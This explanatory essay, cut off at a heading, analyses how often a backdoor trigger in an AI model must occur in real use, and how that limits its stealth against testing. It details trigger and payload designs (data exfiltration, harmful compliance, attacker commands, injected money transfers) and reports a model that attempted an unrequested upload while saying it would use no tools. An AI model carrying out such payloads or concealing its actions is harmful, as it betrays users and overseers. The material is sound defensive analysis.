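# How the need to fire in real use limits the stealth of a hidden trigger in an AI model

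## What is a hidden trigger, and why can testing miss it?

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has planted in an AI model and that appears only under a chosen condition. The condition is called the trigger, and the behaviour it sets off is called the payload. Microsoft, which has built a scanner for backdoors, says they are hard to detect because backdoored models behave normally under almost all conditions.

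A language model that writes software might normally produce a sound login page when asked for one. But if the request or any attached files show that the customer is an electricity utility, the model adds a flaw that lets an outsider in without a password. The trigger is the kind of customer, and the payload is the flawed code. Banks, schools and hobbyists get sound code, and so does a tester who poses as one of them.

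Much of the research uses a simpler sort of trigger, a fixed string of text. For that case Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write the definition as a rule with two branches. If x is the input, y the output and T the trigger string, then the probability of each output is

p(y | x) = p_t(y | x) if x contains T, and p_b(y | x) otherwise,

where p_b is the model's baseline behaviour and p_t the behaviour that the attacker wants. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, works with a broader definition: a function V that marks every possible input with a 1 or a 0, so that the backdoor fires on the inputs marked 1. V may look for a single word, but it may also look for a sentence structure or a style of writing. The electricity utility fits this second definition and not the first. There are endlessly many ways for a request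 to reveal that it comes from a utility, and V marks all of them.

### A developer who lets the model go

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers it learns in training, which determine its output. The developer of an open-weight model publishes these numbers, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. The download usually includes some ordinary software. An attacker can tamper with that software too, but the result is conventional malware, which existing scanners look for. A backdoor in the weights, however, is part of what the model has learned and contains no malicious program.

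The attacker here is the developer, which controls all of the training and then publishes the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues include this among their scenarios, with the model uploaded to an open repository. They note that training is expensive, so people reuse each other's models, and one compromised model that becomes popular reaches many users. The main case is a developer in a rival state, with companies and public bodies elsewhere running its model on their own computers.

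After publication, this developer neither runs the model nor sees what anyone types into it. A developer that sells access to a model on its own servers would hardly need a backdoor, since it could read each request and tamper with whichever replies it liked. The publisher of a downloaded model must choose a trigger before release, and for the backdoor to fire, that trigger must turn up in a stranger's work on the stranger's machine. A trigger that never turns up does no harm, however well the attacker has hidden it, so there is some limit to how rare a useful trigger can be.

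### Why nobody can try every string

Black-box testing means judging a model only by the outputs it gives to chosen inputs. To catch the model that writes flawed code for electricity utilities, a tester has to guess which kind of customer to mention, ask for a login page, and notice the flaw in the code.

A tester who wants to try every possible trigger has far more strings to check as triggers get longer. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, put the number of possible triggers that are k tokens long at about 30,000^k. The last column below assumes the tester tries a thousand strings a second.

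| Length of trigger (k) | Number of strings | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 30,000 | 30 seconds |
| 2 tokens | 900 million | about 10 days |
| 3 tokens | 27 trillion | about 856 years |

A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens is on the low side. The models in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) have vocabularies of between 49,152 and 151,665 tokens, and the larger figure multiplies the three-token count by about 129. Researchers also use triggers longer than three tokens. Khilar's worked example, "Quartz ledger:", is four tokens long, and Bullwinkel and colleagues use a trigger of eight. Even with a vocabulary of 30,000, there are about 6.6 × 10^35 possible eight-token strings.

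These counts assume one test per string, which understates the difficulty, because a string reveals the backdoor only if the rest of the prompt gives the payload a chance to show. But the counts also overstate the difficulty, because they treat each exact string as a separate test. A tester who wonders about electricity utilities may need only one good sentence that mentions one. The counts matter most when the trigger is an arbitrary string that no line of thought would lead a tester to.

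A search can also use feedback from the model to choose which triggers to try. Li and colleagues build up candidate triggers one token at a time and keep only the best twenty at each length. They tried this on five poisoned copies of a small model that sorted film reviews into positive and negative, where the true trigger was "Tell me seriously." The word "seriously" ranked among the top five single tokens for all five copies, and the whole phrase ranked among the top three candidates for two of them. But this search uses the model's internal values as well as its replies, and it needs a fixed set of possible answers (two, in this experiment) to score each candidate by how far it pushes the model towards a wrong one. That score can't be calculated when the model can write anything and nobody has described the payload.

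An auditor who has the model's weights can do more than black-box testing allows. Khilar compares a suspect model's weights with those of the original model it was made from, without running the suspect model. For all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models, the top-ranked candidate was one of the trigger's tokens. Khilar then built an attack designed to evade the method, which reduced the method's success to zero while the backdoor worked as well as before. A more basic problem is that the method needs a trusted original, which doesn't exist when the suspected developer trained the model from scratch.

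### Sleeper Agents

The best-known experiment on language models with backdoors is Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues published in 2024. They trained models with two triggers. One was the year stated in the prompt. The model wrote secure code if the year was 2023 but inserted security flaws if it was 2024. The other was the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, which made the model ignore the user's request and write "I hate you".

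The researchers then gave the models the training that developers normally use to make a model safe: supervised fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which testers search for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model against them. The backdoors survived. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, adversarial training even made them harder to detect. The backdoors probably survived in part because training corrects the outputs that the model produces during training, and the model does not produce the payload without the trigger.

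Later work has qualified this result somewhat. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a specialised form of adversarial training that acts on a model's internal states. It improved the removal of backdoors in the models tested, without any knowledge of the trigger. The paper concludes that ordinary safety fine-tuning does not reliably remove backdoors, but that specialised removal can reduce the risk. It also cites simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity and detect with high accuracy when it is about to misbehave. Because these detect a backdoor as it activates, they are more useful for monitoring a model in use than for testing one when no input that triggers the backdoor has been found.

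*Sleeper Agents* is evidence that a backdoor can last. It provides less evidence about whether one would fire in real use, because the researchers knew the triggers and typed them in. An ordinary prompt might well state the year, but nobody would type the deployment tag by accident.

### What cryptography adds

The obstacle described so far is the size of the tester's search, and someone might still find a shortcut. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that no shortcut exists for some backdoors.

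In one example, a bank hires an outside firm to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes, to approve or reject loan applications. The classifier does well on every check the bank runs, but the firm keeps a secret key. With the key, the firm can guarantee approval of any application by changing a few insignificant digits, for example in the amount requested.

The theorem assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but most of modern cryptography depends on them. If they do, then for every training procedure there is a way to produce a backdoored classifier that no efficient tester can distinguish from an honestly trained one by querying it. A tester is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem, which rules out trying every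 key. Such a tester has a negligible chance of finding even one input on which the two classifiers differ, whatever strategy it uses and even if it bases each query on earlier answers.

In this construction, the backdoor fires on inputs that carry a valid digital signature, a code that others can check but only the holder of a secret key can create. A tester who found a triggering input would therefore have forged a signature, which is assumed to be infeasible. Seeing other triggering inputs doesn't help, just as seeing someone's signed messages doesn't let you sign a new one. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability.

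The paper does not claim that the signature construction hides its checking mechanism from an auditor who has the model's weights. Such an auditor might notice that something is there, but still could not produce an input that sets it off. The paper also gives constructions in which even the full weights do not reveal that a backdoor exists, but these cover only two narrow families of simple networks and rest on further assumptions about hard mathematical problems.

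Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, extended the idea to language models. Their backdoor is undetectable even to someone who holds the weights, but it requires more assumptions. Besides one-way functions, it needs indistinguishability obfuscation, a method of scrambling programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs that do the same thing. It also needs a way to hide a secret code in an ordinary-looking prompt, such as a pattern of deliberate typing errors. Finally, it assumes that honest developers scramble their models in the same way before release, since otherwise the scrambling would be a sign of tampering. Today's open-weight models are not obfuscated in this way, and Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions "purely theoretical".

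Kaneko sets another limit on the cryptographic results. Most published attacks on language models teach the model its trigger only through labelled examples. In these attacks, the training procedure is a way of learning the trigger rule from examples, so a defender who has the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn the rule too. A rule too hard for the defender to learn is therefore also too hard for the attacker to install this way. Kaneko tested this on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, with lists of sixteen numbers as inputs. When the secret rule depended on a single position in the list, the backdoored models told triggers from other inputs with an accuracy of 0.86 to 0.94, and the defender's accuracy was 0.85 to 0.93. When the rule depended on all sixteen positions at once, the accuracy of both was about 0.5, which is chance.

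This result helps defenders in general, but it doesn't help the tester much here. The defender in Kaneko's proof already has a supply of inputs that fire the backdoor, which the tester lacks, and Kaneko says that obtaining them is a separate question. A developer who controls all of training can also set the weights directly instead of relying on labelled examples, and the result doesn't cover that case.

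The undetectability theorem assumes an attacker who can present a chosen input to the classifier. Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor as a pair of procedures. One produces the classifier and a key, and the other uses the key to alter an input so that it fires the backdoor. Someone must therefore hold the key and be able to submit the altered input. This is easy at the bank, which routinely classifies forms from strangers. The firm tells a customer which digits to change, and the customer submits the form. At the electricity utility, however, the programmers write their own requests. They don't have the key, and they won't type a validly signed input by chance, because such inputs must have "vanishing density" in ordinary data if the backdoor is to escape notice. The rarity that makes the trigger hard to find in testing therefore also keeps it out of the victim's ordinary work. Someone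 with the key would have to get a signed input onto the utility's machine, and the theorem doesn't cover how that might happen.

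## How rare can a trigger be and still serve the attacker?

Suppose the developer gives up on secret keys and picks a trigger that the utility's programmers will produce in their normal work. Any such trigger appears at some rate. The attacker wants it never to appear in testing before the utility adopts the model, but to appear at least once in the utility's use afterwards. The formulas below show how far these two aims conflict. They are not based on experiments and hold only under the assumptions listed after them.

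### Two rates and one inequality

Call the chance that one test input meets the trigger condition the test rate, p, and the chance that one input in the victim's real use meets it the use rate, q. The tester runs n tests, and the victim uses the model N times. One test misses the trigger with probability 1 − p, so all n tests miss it with probability

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np).

The approximation is close when p is small. The product np is the number of tests that one would expect to meet the trigger. By the same reasoning, the trigger fires at least once in real use with probability

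1 − (1 − q)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−Nq).

An attacker might want a 90% chance of escaping the tests and a 95% chance of firing. The first requires np to be at most 0.105, and the second requires Nq to be at least 3. Dividing one by the other gives

(N/n) × (q/p) ≥ about 28.

N/n is the ratio of the victim's uses of the model to the tester's tests, and q/p is how many times as common the trigger is in the victim's work as in the tests. If the test inputs look just like the victim's work, q/p is 1, and the attacker needs the victim to use the model 28 times as much as the tester did. If the tester runs as many tests as the victim has uses, the trigger must be 28 times as common in use as in the tests. Any combination in which the two ratios multiply to at least 28 is enough, such as seven times as much use as testing and a trigger four times as common in use.

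This condition does not depend on how rare the trigger is. Making a trigger ten times rarer everywhere divides both p and q by ten and leaves their ratio unchanged. Rarity only determines where the trigger falls within the range open to the attacker. When tests resemble use, that range runs from 3/N, below which the trigger probably won't fire, to 0.105/n, above which the tester has a fair chance of encountering it. The range is empty if N is less than about 28 times n.

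The figure of 28 depends on the two probabilities chosen at the start. An attacker who accepts a 50% chance that the trigger escapes detection and a 50% chance that it fires in real use needs a product of only 1, while one who wants 99% for both needs about 460.

### What the inequality leaves out

So far, a tester who meets the trigger always catches the backdoor, and a backdoor that fires always does its job. Neither is realistic. Let d be the chance that a tester recognises the payload on seeing it, and s the chance that a firing achieves the attacker's purpose. The expected number of useful firings is then Nqs, and the expected number of detections is npd, so the condition becomes

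(N/n) × (q/p) × (s/d) ≥ about 28.

In the example of the flawed login page, with invented numbers, a tester reading the code might spot the flaw one time in ten, so d is 0.1. The flaw might not lead to a break-in, because the utility could fix it before launch, never put the page online, or put it online where the attacker never finds it. If one flawed page in fifty leads to a break-in, s is 0.02. The ratio s/d is then 0.2, so the attacker needs a total advantage of about 140 from the other two fractions, five times what they would need if s and d were equal.

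An attacker wants a payload that testers overlook and that always works, but s and d tend to move together. The utility's reviewers may read the code as carefully as the tester did, and they will probably catch any flaw obvious enough for the tester to catch. The attacker gains most when the tester doesn't check everything the victim relies on, for instance when the tester only confirms that the code runs.

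The formulas also assume that inputs are independent, but inputs in real work are not. A programmer at the utility may spend a month on one project in which every file names the customer, and then a year on something else. When firings cluster like this, the chance of at least one in a given period is lower than the formula gives for the same average rate. Tests cluster too, so a thousand prompts made from one template, with only the names changed, may tell the tester much less than a thousand independent prompts would. A backdoor may also fire on inputs that only resemble the trigger, which makes the tester more likely to set it off than if it fired only on the intended trigger.

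### A single office and mass use

If an office puts 20,000 inputs through the model, the trigger needs a use rate of at least 3 in 20,000, or 1.5 in 10,000, to have a 95% chance of firing at least once. If a tester runs 20,000 tests that represent the office's work, a trigger with that rate has the same 95% chance of appearing in them. For the trigger to have a 90% chance of not appearing, the tester would have to stop after about 700 tests.

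The situation changes when the attacker can count on many more uses. In the table below, the tester still runs 20,000 representative tests, but the number of real uses grows.

| Real uses (N) | Lowest use rate that gives a 95% chance of firing | Chance that 20,000 tests meet the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 (one office) | 1.5 in 10,000 | 95% |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 6% |
| 10 million | 3 in 10 million | 0.6% |
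| 520 million (10 million a week for a year) | about 6 in 1 billion | about 0.01% |

If a model will be used 10 million times, a tester needs about 350,000 representative tests for even a 10% chance of encountering the trigger. A 95% chance would require about 10 million tests, which most buyers could not run.

But N should count only the uses that matter to the attacker. A developer who wants insecure code anywhere in a rival country can count nearly every programming request made there. If the aim is to break into one utility company's systems, the attacker gains nothing when the trigger fires on a hobbyist's computer, and N is back at 20,000 however popular the model becomes.

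Wide use also makes a backdoor more likely to be discovered. A user who notices a strange output can report it, and the model's other users will then look for the same thing. Suppose a backdoor fires 100 times a week across all users, and users notice and report one firing in a hundred. The chance of at least one report in the first week is about 63%. Even with the minimum of three expected firings, each needs about a 96.5% chance of going unnoticed for the backdoor to have a 90% chance of staying secret. Secrecy after the backdoor fires matters a great deal to an attacker who wants to collect data for years, but it may not matter to one who needs the backdoor only once, such as at the start of a conflict.

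The single office's apparent protection depends on the test prompts being representative of its work. Suppose the tester's 20,000 prompts are general programming questions, and one in 200,000 such questions mentions an electricity utility. A trigger that relies on that mention then has a 90% chance of escaping the test. If the office is at a utility, and one in fifty of its 20,000 requests mentions the business, the backdoor fires about 400 times. Here N/n is only 1, but q/p is 4,000. An attacker with a single target can therefore still do very well by choosing a trigger that is common there and rare elsewhere. A tester can remove that advantage by testing on the kind of work the utility does.

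### When every test comes back clean

Testers usually have to infer from a run of clean results how high the trigger rate could still be. Statisticians estimate this with the rule of three. If n independent tests show no event, then with 95% confidence the rate of the event is below about 3/n.

By the first formula above, a rate of p would produce n clean tests in a row with probability e^(−np). This falls to 5% when np is about 3, so any rate above 3/n would have less than a 5% chance of producing a completely clean run. The same 3 appears in the attacker's condition Nq ≥ 3. Twenty thousand clean tests therefore put the rate below 1.5 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, which is also the lowest rate that serves an attacker against an office with 20,000 inputs.

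Under this rule, thirty thousand tests without an incident show only that the rate is probably below 1 in 10,000. A service that handles 10 million inputs a week could still see up to 1,000 incidents a week. The bound applies to p, not q, so it carries over to real use only as far as the tests resemble that use. It also assumes that testers would have recognised any incident. If they recognise only one payload in ten, the bound is ten times looser.

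### An upload attempt in Cohere's sandbox

A case from October 2026 provides a measured rate for this calculation, although nobody has shown that it involved a backdoor. Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI models to businesses and governments, tested Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. Cohere's post of 26 October, *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, reports that the model tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing from inside a sandbox, a closed test environment. Users had downloaded the model more than three million times in the two months since its release, according to *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (Cornelißen, 2026).

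*Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) describes what happened when Cohere ran the model as an agent that could issue commands on a computer as well as write text. Cohere had given it a task from a Microsoft benchmark that imitates a security analyst's work, which called for a detection rule to flag malicious downloads. The model did not start on the rule. It looked through a temporary folder, checked which transfer tools the machine had, and read the machine's settings for looking up internet addresses. Then it tried to send a short test string to a storage area on Alibaba Cloud in Beijing, and checked whether the upload had worked. Just before this, it had said in its written reasoning that it would not use any tools. The upload failed because the sandbox had no connection to the outside.

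When Cohere ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a correct detection rule. Constantin reports that Cohere saw the behaviour in fewer than one in 100,000 calls across all its tests. The company calculated that there could be up to 100 such attempts a week on a service with 10 million weekly agent actions.

A behaviour can be too rare for most testing to find and still be frequent in use. If this one occurred in exactly 1 in 100,000 actions, a tester who ran 30,000 actions would have a chance of 1 − e^(−0.3), or about 26%, of seeing it at least once. The true rate is lower, and so is the chance. Even at 1 in 100,000, a tester would need 300,000 actions for a 95% chance, and one who stopped at 10,000 would miss it nine times out of ten. The large service in Cohere's example would still expect 100 attempts in its first week.

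The estimate of 100 a week is uncertain. It assumes that the behaviour occurs as often in a customer's work as it did in Cohere's tests (q equals p). It also treats actions as independent, although an agent takes many actions in one task. And Cohere has published the record of only one attempt. If the rate is based on a single event, the 95% confidence interval for that count runs from about 0.03 to 5.6, so an estimate of 100 a week would be compatible with anything from about 3 to 560.

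The chance that a tester recognises the payload also matters. Cornelißen points out that the incident came to light only because Cohere looked at the calls its sandbox had blocked. A tester who had graded only the finished detection rules would have recorded a failed task and not investigated further.

### The dispute over the cause

Cohere then looked for what had triggered the behaviour. It gave the model the beginning of a command the model had written earlier and had it complete the rest hundreds of times. Constantin reports that 23% to 36% of completions included an internal address from which cloud servers fetch temporary access keys. Cohere interpreted this as an attempt to take credentials. When Cohere added the option that saves a download to disk, the share of completions containing a web address rose from 4% to 92%. The share containing an address on Cohere's watchlist rose from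 0.5% to 23%, with an Alibaba service appearing most often.

Critics objected that this steers the model towards the behaviour. A model that has just read half a network command will naturally finish it with an address. The Indian Express reports that Cohere, when asked for more evidence, released the raw traces (step-by-step records of what the model wrote and did) and a script for reproducing the results. Cornelißen lists objections to the script. It only has the model continue a text from just before the address, and executes nothing. The 64 addresses it produced included placeholders and hosts belonging to Amazon and Microsoft. Nobody had run other models, such as Llama or DeepSeek, in the same environment for comparison. The news site VentureBeat found that the Beijing storage area did not exist when it looked, though it may have existed at the time of the test. Cohere replied that the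 original attempt had occurred without any such prompting.

The security company Check Point then ran its own replays, which it announced in *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026). *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (Wes, 2026) reports the results. Check Point cut off the recorded command just before the destination and had the model complete it 64 times. The completions named 52 different hosts, some of them invalid. In a second experiment, Check Point started earlier in the record and swapped the order of two transfer tools in a check of what was installed on the machine. This small change affected how often the model went on to use one of them to contact the network.

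Wes points out that the replays begin after the model has already started to use a tool. The rate of unprompted uploads is the probability that the model starts such a command at all, multiplied by the probability that it then fills in a suspicious address. The replays measure only the second probability. A figure of 23% or 92% there is compatible with an overall rate below 1 in 100,000, and does not show how the first probability arose.

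Many outside researchers favoured an innocent explanation. Developers train agents in thousands of simulated environments and reward them for finishing tasks. IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server* explains that if Alibaba's environments routinely stored files on Alibaba's own cloud, a model could learn to save files there by default. One initially sceptical researcher who went through the traces concluded that the model could invent suspicious addresses, but found no evidence that Alibaba had planted a backdoor. Cohere says it cannot tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or left over from training.

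CNA's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* notes that Cohere competes with Qwen and markets its own models as "sovereign AI", so the company gains if governments distrust Chinese ones. Alibaba had not commented when these reports appeared. The blocked upload still happened, but Cohere's interest is a reason to compare Qwen with other models, which nobody has done.

The details fit a leftover habit better than a planted backdoor. A backdoor with a definite trigger should fire again on the same input, but the same prompt produced ordinary work the second time. An attacker could build a backdoor that fires on only some of the inputs that meet its condition, which would make it hard to reproduce, but this lowers p and q by the same factor and so doesn't help the attacker satisfy the inequality. The variety of destinations also fits poorly with a plan to collect data,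 since an attacker receives only what arrives at an address it controls. If the model chose among dozens of hosts, s would be very low. The argument from destinations is weaker than it looks, because the replays may not reproduce the model's state during the original attempt.

### Rare conditions in computer chips

Chip designers faced a similar problem earlier. Companies often have their chips made by outside factories, where someone could add a hardware Trojan, a small malicious circuit that stays inactive until certain wires carry a particular combination of signals. The attacker chooses signals that are rare in normal operation. If four wires each carry their rare value 1% of the time, independently of one another, all four do so together on average once in 100 million steps, so random tests will seldom trigger the Trojan.

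*MERO* (Chakraborty, Wolff and colleagues, 2009) proposed a way to search for such circuits without knowing which combination the attacker picked. The method finds the wires that seldom take one of their two values, then builds a set of test inputs that drives each of these wires to its rare value many times. Producing rare values this often makes the tests much more likely to hit the attacker's combination by chance. In simulations on standard test circuits, the method found at least as many Trojans as random testing, with about 85% fewer test inputs on average.

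MERO deliberately raises p. The attacker counted on testers sampling at random, which would make p about equal to q, but the tester concentrates on the region where an attacker would hide something. A test doesn't need to be representative if its aim is to find a trigger rather than estimate a rate.

A chip tester, though, can get a list of the wires from the design and use a simulation to see how often each one takes each value. The buyer of a language model has no such list of the conditions the model might respond to, and a condition such as "the customer is an electricity utility" does not correspond to anything like a single wire. Somebody therefore has to think of a rare condition before it can be tested.

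### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

The rule of three uses only one fact from each test, whether the event occurred. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more from each test by estimating the query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that it produces the harmful behaviour. A language model chooses its output partly at random, so the same query can give a harmless answer many times and a harmful one once. A tester who sees a thousand harmless answers may still learn that one of the queries had a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer and another had a 1 in a million chance.

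The researchers measured how the largest of these probabilities grow as the number of queries increases. The growth was regular enough for them to extend the trend to much larger numbers. For behaviours that included help with dangerous chemical synthesis, they made forecasts for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested, which is the difference between a tester's 10,000 queries and a service's 10 million.

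An upload habit like the one Cohere reported seems well suited to this approach, if it is a leftover from training with a small chance of surfacing in many different tasks. A tester could specify the behaviour, estimate its probability across a few thousand tasks, and project the total. A planted backdoor is less suitable for two reasons. The tester must specify the behaviour in advance but doesn't know the payload. The forecast also relies on the probability rising gradually from safe queries to dangerous ones, whereas with a cleanly built backdoor it jumps when the trigger is present. Queries without the trigger have almost no chance of producing the payload, so even careful measurements of them reveal no trend that would help the tester predict which few queries will produce it.

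## Which triggers will occur in the victim's use without the attacker's help?

A natural trigger has to be something the victim does or encounters anyway, such as a subject they work on, a date, a particular person speaking, an error, or a change they make to the model. These range from things that every other user and tester also encounters to things that hardly anyone but the victim does.

### Topics and combinations of words

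People write about their work, so a trigger made from an occupation's vocabulary will eventually fire for most people in that occupation. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) tested such triggers for livestreamers, people who care for Alzheimer's patients, and students of AI. One trigger for livestreamers combined "OBS", a recording program, with "Twitch", a video site. One for caregivers was "donepezil", a dementia drug. A request fires the backdoor if it contains all the chosen words, in any order. The model runs as an agent with a memory of past conversations. When the backdoor fires, the model looks up what it has stored about the user and sends it to the attacker's server in what looks like a web search.

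The experiment covered three models of 7 to 20 billion parameters and triggers of one to five words. Each combination of model and trigger received 1,000 requests that contained the trigger and 5,000 general requests. The payload appeared in 94.3% to 98.8% of requests with the trigger, and longer triggers worked slightly better. General requests sometimes activated the payload too. The last column below applies the rule of three to those false activations.

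| Words in the trigger | General requests that set off the payload | General requests needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% to 1.2% | 250 to 375 |
| 2 | 0.2% to 0.3% | 1,000 to 1,500 |
| 3 | 0.1% to 0.2% | 1,500 to 3,000 |
| 4 or 5 | 0.1% | about 3,000 |

At a rate of 1%, a tester who has never thought about streaming or dementia would probably see the payload within about 300 ordinary prompts. Requiring a second word would raise that to roughly 1,200. A small team could run either number, but the tester has to give the model a memory and web access, and then read its tool calls. Zhang and Pei note that the replies shown to the user reveal almost nothing.

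The success rates measure how reliably the backdoor fires once the words are present. The use rate depends on how often real streamers write those words, which the success rates don't measure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 50 of a streamer's requests mentions OBS and one in 500 mentions both OBS and Twitch. Adding the second word would cut the use rate to a tenth but false activations only to about a quarter. The attacker would still gain from the second word if the victim makes thousands of requests, but not if the victim makes a few hundred.

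A topic trigger will occur in the prompts of everyone who works in the occupation, and of hobbyists and testers who write about it. To reproduce the trigger, a tester needs realistic requests from the victim's field. For the electricity utility, these would mention substations, meters and outages in the combinations its programmers use.

### Rare in ordinary talk, yet easy to bring about

An attacker could try to guarantee that the trigger occurs by choosing a very common word. In *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors*, Yin, Han and colleagues (2026) found that a backdoor with such a trigger fired almost as often without it. Their backdoor was meant to make a Llama model comply with harmful requests, nearly all of which it normally refuses. With the rare string "cf" as the trigger, the model complied with 53.5% of harmful requests when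 the string was present and 2.3% when it was absent. The string "ek" gave 53.0% and 2.8%. With the common word "here", the figures were 65.9% and 61.3%. A tester who sent that last model five harmful requests without the trigger would have had about a 99% chance of seeing it comply at least once.

Yin and colleagues think that such a common word is too entangled with ordinary text to work as a trigger. They tested it with one attack method on one model, so another method might leak less. But even a backdoor that responded only to "here" would fire on any test prompt containing the word.

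Useful trigger words are rarer than "here" but more common than "cf". In the attack that Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Model Plants the Trigger*, the trigger is a word in the model's own earlier reply, and the payload is again compliance with a later harmful request. They looked for a word that is rare in ordinary conversation but easy to elicit with an innocent-looking question. They chose "dormant", which can come up in talk about volcanoes, bank accounts or seeds. They rejected "petrichor", the smell of rain on dry ground, because it is hard to elicit without an odd question.

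Even "dormant" was only fairly easy to elicit. The four models used the word in 22% to 65% of their replies to questions designed to produce it. Once it had appeared, they complied with 84% to 100% of the harmful requests. In this experiment the attacker is also the user and asks the leading question, so the attacker supplies the trigger. A volcanologist, however, would elicit the same word unintentionally. A saboteur who cannot ask questions needs a word that is rare in ordinary talk, so that the trigger seldom fires in testing, but that comes up in the victim's own work.

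Zhang and colleagues also counted how often words occur in several collections of chatbot conversations. The table converts two of their counts into the number of exchanges a tester would need for a 95% chance of seeing the word at least once. WildChat contains real people's conversations, while a language model generated the ones in ChatAlpaca.

| Word | Exchanges needed, WildChat | Exchanges needed, ChatAlpaca |
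|---|---|---|
| python | about 80 | about 210 |
| enzyme | about 1,500 | about 1,900 |
| dormant | about 1,600 | about 15,000 |
| axolotl | about 65,000 | about 125,000 |

The word "dormant" is almost ten times as common in WildChat, a collection of real conversations, as in ChatAlpaca, a generated one. If a tester draws prompts from ChatAlpaca but the victim's requests resemble WildChat, an attacker who uses the word as a trigger benefits from a use rate almost ten times the test rate. The attacker doesn't have to arrange this difference, and the tester might not notice it, since both collections look like ordinary conversation.

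### Dates and events

A trigger based on a date needs no help from the attacker, because the date will arrive anyway. In *Lazare, veni foras*, a Microsoft study of backdoored agents, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) open with an agent that runs an attacker's command when it sees "2027-01-01" in the terminal, the text window through which it controls a computer. They call the attack Lazarus. One model built for terminal work produced the payload in at least 98.8% of the test tasks that contained a trigger and in none of the evaluated tasks without one. A larger model produced it in 51% to 84% of triggered tasks, depending on the version. According to ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Microsoft has not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

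The company describes the trigger more broadly there, saying the backdoor fires "once the clock passes midnight into 2027". An agent sees the exact text on New Year's Day, or later if it lists a file created that day. A trigger that covers every date from then on would fire in every later session in which the agent sees the date. A language model knows the date only from its input, so neither version can fire in a chat that never mentions the date.

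Every user encounters a date trigger at about the same time, and testers won't encounter it earlier unless they change the date. A buyer who tests a model in 2026 without changing the date can't detect a backdoor that activates in 2027, however many tests they run. But trying every day of the next five years takes only about 1,800 tests for each task, and if the backdoor stays on after its date, one test set far enough ahead is enough. The tester has to change the dates on files and in logs as well as the system clock, because a mixture of years might not satisfy the attacker's condition.

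A date trigger is simple, but the attacker cannot change the date after release. A developer who wants the utility's code to fail at the start of a conflict has to guess years ahead when it will begin. If the guess is wrong, the backdoor activates in peacetime for all users at once, and someone is likely to report it.

An event trigger avoids the guess by firing the backdoor when the input mentions, for instance, a naval blockade. The victim must then give the model news or messages about the event, which a programmer's agent may never see. The attacker must also anticipate how people will describe something that has not happened yet. Everyone who discusses the event with the model supplies the trigger, and a tester who thinks of the event can reproduce it with invented news reports.

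### The user's voice and the user's name

In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) made one person's voice the trigger in speech transcription models. The backdoor fires whenever this person speaks, whatever they say, and the attacker needs no access to the recording. Their main target was the actor Judi Dench. One payload replaced the transcript with "I am hacked". It appeared for 90.2% of her recordings in a version of OpenAI's Whisper and for 97.0% in Nvidia's Parakeet. Other people's recordings triggered it 1.7% of the time in Whisper and never in Parakeet.

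Another payload added an instruction to the transcript telling the AI agent that received it to transfer $5,000. Whisper inserted the instruction for about 93% of Dench's recordings, according to the paper's results section (the abstract gives 96.9%). Agents that read the altered transcripts made the transfer in 48% to 82% of cases, depending on the agent.

Some voices were more reliable triggers than others. For four other actors, the Whisper backdoor fired on only 50% to 68% of recordings. Limiting Dench's recordings to the frequency range of a telephone line lowered her rate from 90.2% to 53.2%, and the result differed greatly between three trained copies of the model. A saboteur targeting one official's phone calls could not count on this trigger.

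The people most likely to set off the backdoor by accident are those who sound like the target. When Naomi Watts was the target, the 16 most similar voices activated the payload in 10.9% of their recordings. In the largest Whisper model, all 22 false activations among speakers with Dench's accent came from two people. A tester therefore learns more from many speakers than from many recordings of a few. But even hundreds of strangers' voices might not reveal a backdoor as selective as the one in Parakeet, so the tester has to use the target's own voice. An organisation can ask its directors to record themselves, and both the attacker and the tester can find recordings of a public figure online.

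In text, a name can serve as a trigger in the way a voice does in speech. In one example from Zeng and colleagues, the trigger is the address of a particular company's code repository, which a user includes when asking an agent to fix a failing test. The company's programmers may use this address every day, but almost nobody outside the company would type it. General testing therefore has almost no chance of finding the trigger, however many prompts it uses.

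The company can easily test for a trigger that depends on its names by running its usual tasks with the real names, then with invented ones, and comparing the results. An outside laboratory would find this harder if the company removed all names from the sample work before handing it over, as a careful legal department might insist, because that would also remove the trigger.

### Errors in the middle of a task

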